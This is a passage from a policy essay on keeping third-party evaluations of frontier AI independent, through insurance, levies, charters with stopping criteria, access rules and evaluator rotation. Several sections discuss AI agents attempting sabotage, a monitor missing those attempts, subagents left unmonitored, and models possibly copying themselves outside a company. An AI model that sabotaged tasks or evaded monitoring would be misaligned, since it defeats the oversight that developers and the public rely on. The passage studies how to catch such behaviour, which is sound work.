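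The developer would still choose its insurer and might look for an undemanding one, but an insurer that asked too few questions would lose money when claims arrived. A developer that refused to show its systems to the assessor might get no cover at all. If the law also banned uninsured releases, an insurer could in effect block a release by refusing cover. Insurers already impose some conditions. *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act but requires customers to show that they comply with the Act's governance rules.

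Insurers may also care about harms that a single developer would neglect. Another article from the Institute for Law & AI makes this argument using the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours as well as its owner, so owners tend to spend too little on fire safety. A company that insures the whole street gains much more from each safe house. An insurer covering several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that would help all of them.

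But an insurer's incentive is limited by how much it could lose. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is a twentieth of the $1 billion in damage that Anthropic's draft bill defines as catastrophic. An insurer that can lose only $50 million has no financial reason to distinguish between a $1 billion disaster and a $100 billion one. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that much isn't available anywhere.

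Insurers may also inspect less than the theory assumes. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says customers worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness and fails to act on it may face a claim itself. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. A law would probably have to require the assessment as well as the insurance.

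It would also have to make developers legally responsible for the damage. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If victims cannot successfully sue the developer, the insurer has little to pay out and little reason to demand safer models.

The hardest problem is that the worst AI disasters may be too large for any insurer and could affect many customers at once. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover these risks itself and charge each developer according to how risky it is. Developers of sufficiently large models would have to participate. But the government would need good evaluators to set the charges, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

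Some people who make these arguments have an interest in the result. Cristian Trout has since worked for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) states that the company did not fund that research. The company also helps fund AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

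### A public levy with assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay for evaluation without letting them choose the evaluator. A separate fund administrator would collect the money, assign a qualified evaluator and pay it. Neither companies nor evaluators would help run the administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget. This resembles the arrangement that produced more honest pollution audits in Gujarat, except that the administrator would assign evaluators through competitive bidding instead of at random.

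An evaluator would bid for the work with a plan that specified the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needed. A committee would reject technically weak bids before comparing prices. The administrator would pay the evaluator on reaching agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A company could object that the assigned evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

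The proposal also deals with disagreements:

- An arbitration body would make binding decisions about access.
- If important information was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had insufficient evidence, so a company could not pass by hiding things.
- A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and second opinions, and neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto them.

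A levy would remove the developer's control over selection and payment, and binding arbitration would weaken its control over access. Social ties would remain, because the few people who can do this work often know each other. Evaluators would also depend on the administrator for future assignments. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave the consequences to regulators and courts, so evaluators could not halt a release themselves. Under a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, only the government could impose binding consequences. It could intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt review by a judge.

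Giving one administrator so much influence is risky because a government hostile or friendly to a particular company could appoint people who share its view. Fixed terms for committee members would limit this interference. Competitive bidding could also take longer than a developer takes to prepare its next model. Assigning an evaluator to a developer for a year or more would avoid a new round of bidding before each release.

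Public control of audits has some precedent. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* cites a comparison of nine auditing systems in which governments, or private auditors they appointed, tended to be more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive. The paper also warns that too much public involvement can make an evaluation system less efficient.

### A charter with stopping criteria

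A developer and its evaluator could agree before testing which results would delay a release. They would also settle how to count failures, who must hear about them, and how quickly the developer must respond. For example, a charter might say:

> The evaluator will give AI agents 100 opportunities to sabotage a task. If the company's monitoring misses more than five attempts, the company will postpone the release until a repeat test. To go ahead anyway, it must send its reasons and the evaluator's finding to its board and the regulator.

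The requirement to explain a refusal follows the rule in the raloxifene trial. It would make an unfavorable finding harder to hide, but the charter would not change who chose the evaluator, who paid it, or what it could see.

Under a voluntary charter, only the developer could postpone the release. An evaluator could perhaps sue the developer for breaking its promise, but few would want to take a large AI company to court. If the law made the charter binding, a regulator could enforce it.

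Developers could get around a charter by negotiating criteria that their models will almost certainly meet. Even honest negotiators will fail to anticipate some dangers. Publishing the criteria before the test would let other experts object to weak ones. The charter could also let the evaluator declare a serious concern that was not on the list, and require the developer to respond as it would to a failed criterion. People could still argue about what counts as "serious", but they would do so in front of the board rather than within the team that built the model.

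### Access, reports and escalation

None of these designs would help much if the evaluator could see only a finished model. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, recommend detailed terms for evaluators who work inside a developer.

They want assessments to be continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. The American nuclear regulator set a precedent by stationing at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Continuous access also lets evaluators check whether repairs last. In its March pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left subagents, the helpers an AI agent can start, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, but later changes to a system can undo such a fix.

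Evaluators would receive any relevant information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. Their quarterly reports would set out the evidence, its limitations and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

Charnock and colleagues propose that serious concerns go first to a senior safety employee, then to the board and, if the company's own governance fails, to a government body. The evaluator would send that body a largely unredacted report, under conditions agreed in advance. They admit that this might discourage developers from taking part while participation is voluntary. They also do not define which findings should trigger escalation, but a charter could.

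Better access lets an evaluator speak with more confidence. Brundage and colleagues measure this with four AI assurance levels:

| Level | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
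| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions and a wider examination of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which it assumed OpenAI's answers were true, seems close to AAL-1. METR's embedded team at Anthropic might reach AAL-2. The levels describe how much an evaluator can establish, so independent funding alone would not raise an evaluation's level.

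### Rotation in a small field

American accounting rules already require rotation and cooling-off periods. For embedded evaluators, a cooling-off period could cover jobs at the developer's competitors as well as at the developer.

Charnock and colleagues discuss both measures but leave them out of their main recommendations, because each has a drawback in a field with so few experts. New evaluators have to learn the developer's systems. If that took three months, it would take up a quarter of a one-year stay but only an eighth of a two-year stay. A long wait between jobs could also discourage good candidates from becoming evaluators.

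Rotating individuals seems better than replacing a whole organisation. In a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, one person could leave every four months. Each would serve for two years, and five experienced members would remain whenever somebody new arrived. Replacing METR would discard what its team had learned and might leave Anthropic with a less capable evaluator. It would also give more organisations access to the company's secrets.

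Where even this is impractical, Charnock et al. suggest that the embedded team's colleagues outside the developer review the team's findings. That would be difficult under METR's agreement with Anthropic, which keeps the embedded team's work from the rest of METR. Anthropic could allow one or two METR employees outside the team to review the work under the same confidentiality rules.

The main obstacle to cooling-off periods is lost income. A pooled fund or levy could pay evaluators while they wait. This would cost far less than training replacements for everyone the rule would otherwise deter, though it could not match the salaries and shares that developers offer.

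### A serious problem three days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. On day seven, the evaluator finds that the developer's monitor missed 12 of 100 sabotage attempts. A monitor that normally misses 3% would miss that many by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. But the test might be faulty, and checking it properly would take about a week.

| Design | Who learns of the problem | Who can delay the release | What the public hears |
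|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The developer, and the fund if its rules require a report | The developer | The evaluator's report, possibly after the release and with redactions |
| Competing verifiers | The developer, and the licensing agency if the law requires a report | The developer, or the verifier if the law requires a certificate before release | Perhaps only that the model has no certificate |
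| Compulsory insurance | The developer and the insurer | The developer, or the insurer if the law bans uninsured releases | Probably nothing, unless the law requires disclosure |
| Public levy | The developer, the body that oversees evaluators, and a regulator if action is needed | The developer, or a regulator with the legal power | A public statement of the result and its limits, after the developer has had a chance to respond |
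| Charter | The developer's safety chief, and also the board and regulator if the company wants to go ahead | The developer, which has promised to wait, or a regulator if the charter is legally binding | That the result crossed the agreed limit, if the charter requires disclosure, and how the developer responded |

Even with the quarterly reports GovAI recommends, the evaluator would need a separate right to announce an urgent finding, because the next report might be almost three months away.

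A legally binding charter and a public levy would work better together over the ten days than either would alone. On day seven, the evaluator would report its finding to the developer's safety chief and the oversight body. On day eight, the protected reserve would fund a second team to start repeating the test on a saved copy of the model. The developer could postpone the release or, on day nine, tell its board and the regulator why it disagreed.

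If the regulator disagreed, it would have only one day to act, which is very little time even with emergency powers. The charter should therefore delay the model's release by default until the second team had finished or the regulator had accepted the developer's explanation. The public could hear on day ten that a serious finding had delayed the model, but learn how the agents had evaded monitoring only after the company had fixed the problem.

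### False alarms, lawsuits and rivals

A rule that delays dangerous releases will sometimes delay safe ones. In the example charter, the company must wait if its monitoring misses more than five of 100 attempts. A monitor with an acceptable true miss rate of 3% would fail this test by chance about 8% of the time. A developer that releases seven models a year with such monitors would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm that year.

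The charter could require a second test of 100 attempts and delay the release further only if the monitor failed both. The acceptable monitor would fail both about 0.7% of the time. But a second test would also make a bad monitor more likely to pass. One that misses 10% of attempts would pass a single test about 6% of the time and at least one of two tests about 11% of the time. The second test seems worthwhile if it is quick and the danger is moderate. For a model that might copy itself outside the company, one failure should probably be enough to delay the release further.

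If an evaluator's false alarm costs a developer a lot of money, the developer might sue. Charnock and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed terms. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who followed established good practice, so that careless ones remained responsible.

An evaluator may also face claims if it approves a model that later causes harm. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that liability in such cases remains almost entirely unresolved, and that open-ended liability discourages people from entering the field. It would be sensible to protect evaluators more strongly when they raise an alarm than when they approve a model, because a mistaken alarm usually just delays the developer, while a careless approval can hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

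Developers also fear that if they delay a release, rivals will keep going. The leading model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so a one-week delay could shorten a developer's time in the lead by a seventh. A compulsory levy or insurance rule would at least apply to every large developer in the same country, but competing proposals in Congress were unlikely to advance soon, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* in October 2026. Developers could agree to use the same stopping criteria, although agreeing with competitors to delay products might raise antitrust concerns.

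Neither approach would bind a foreign company that released its model for anyone to download. This is a serious objection to a long, general pause by one country, but a weaker one to a short delay to fix a known fault, because a rival's release would not make the faulty model safer.
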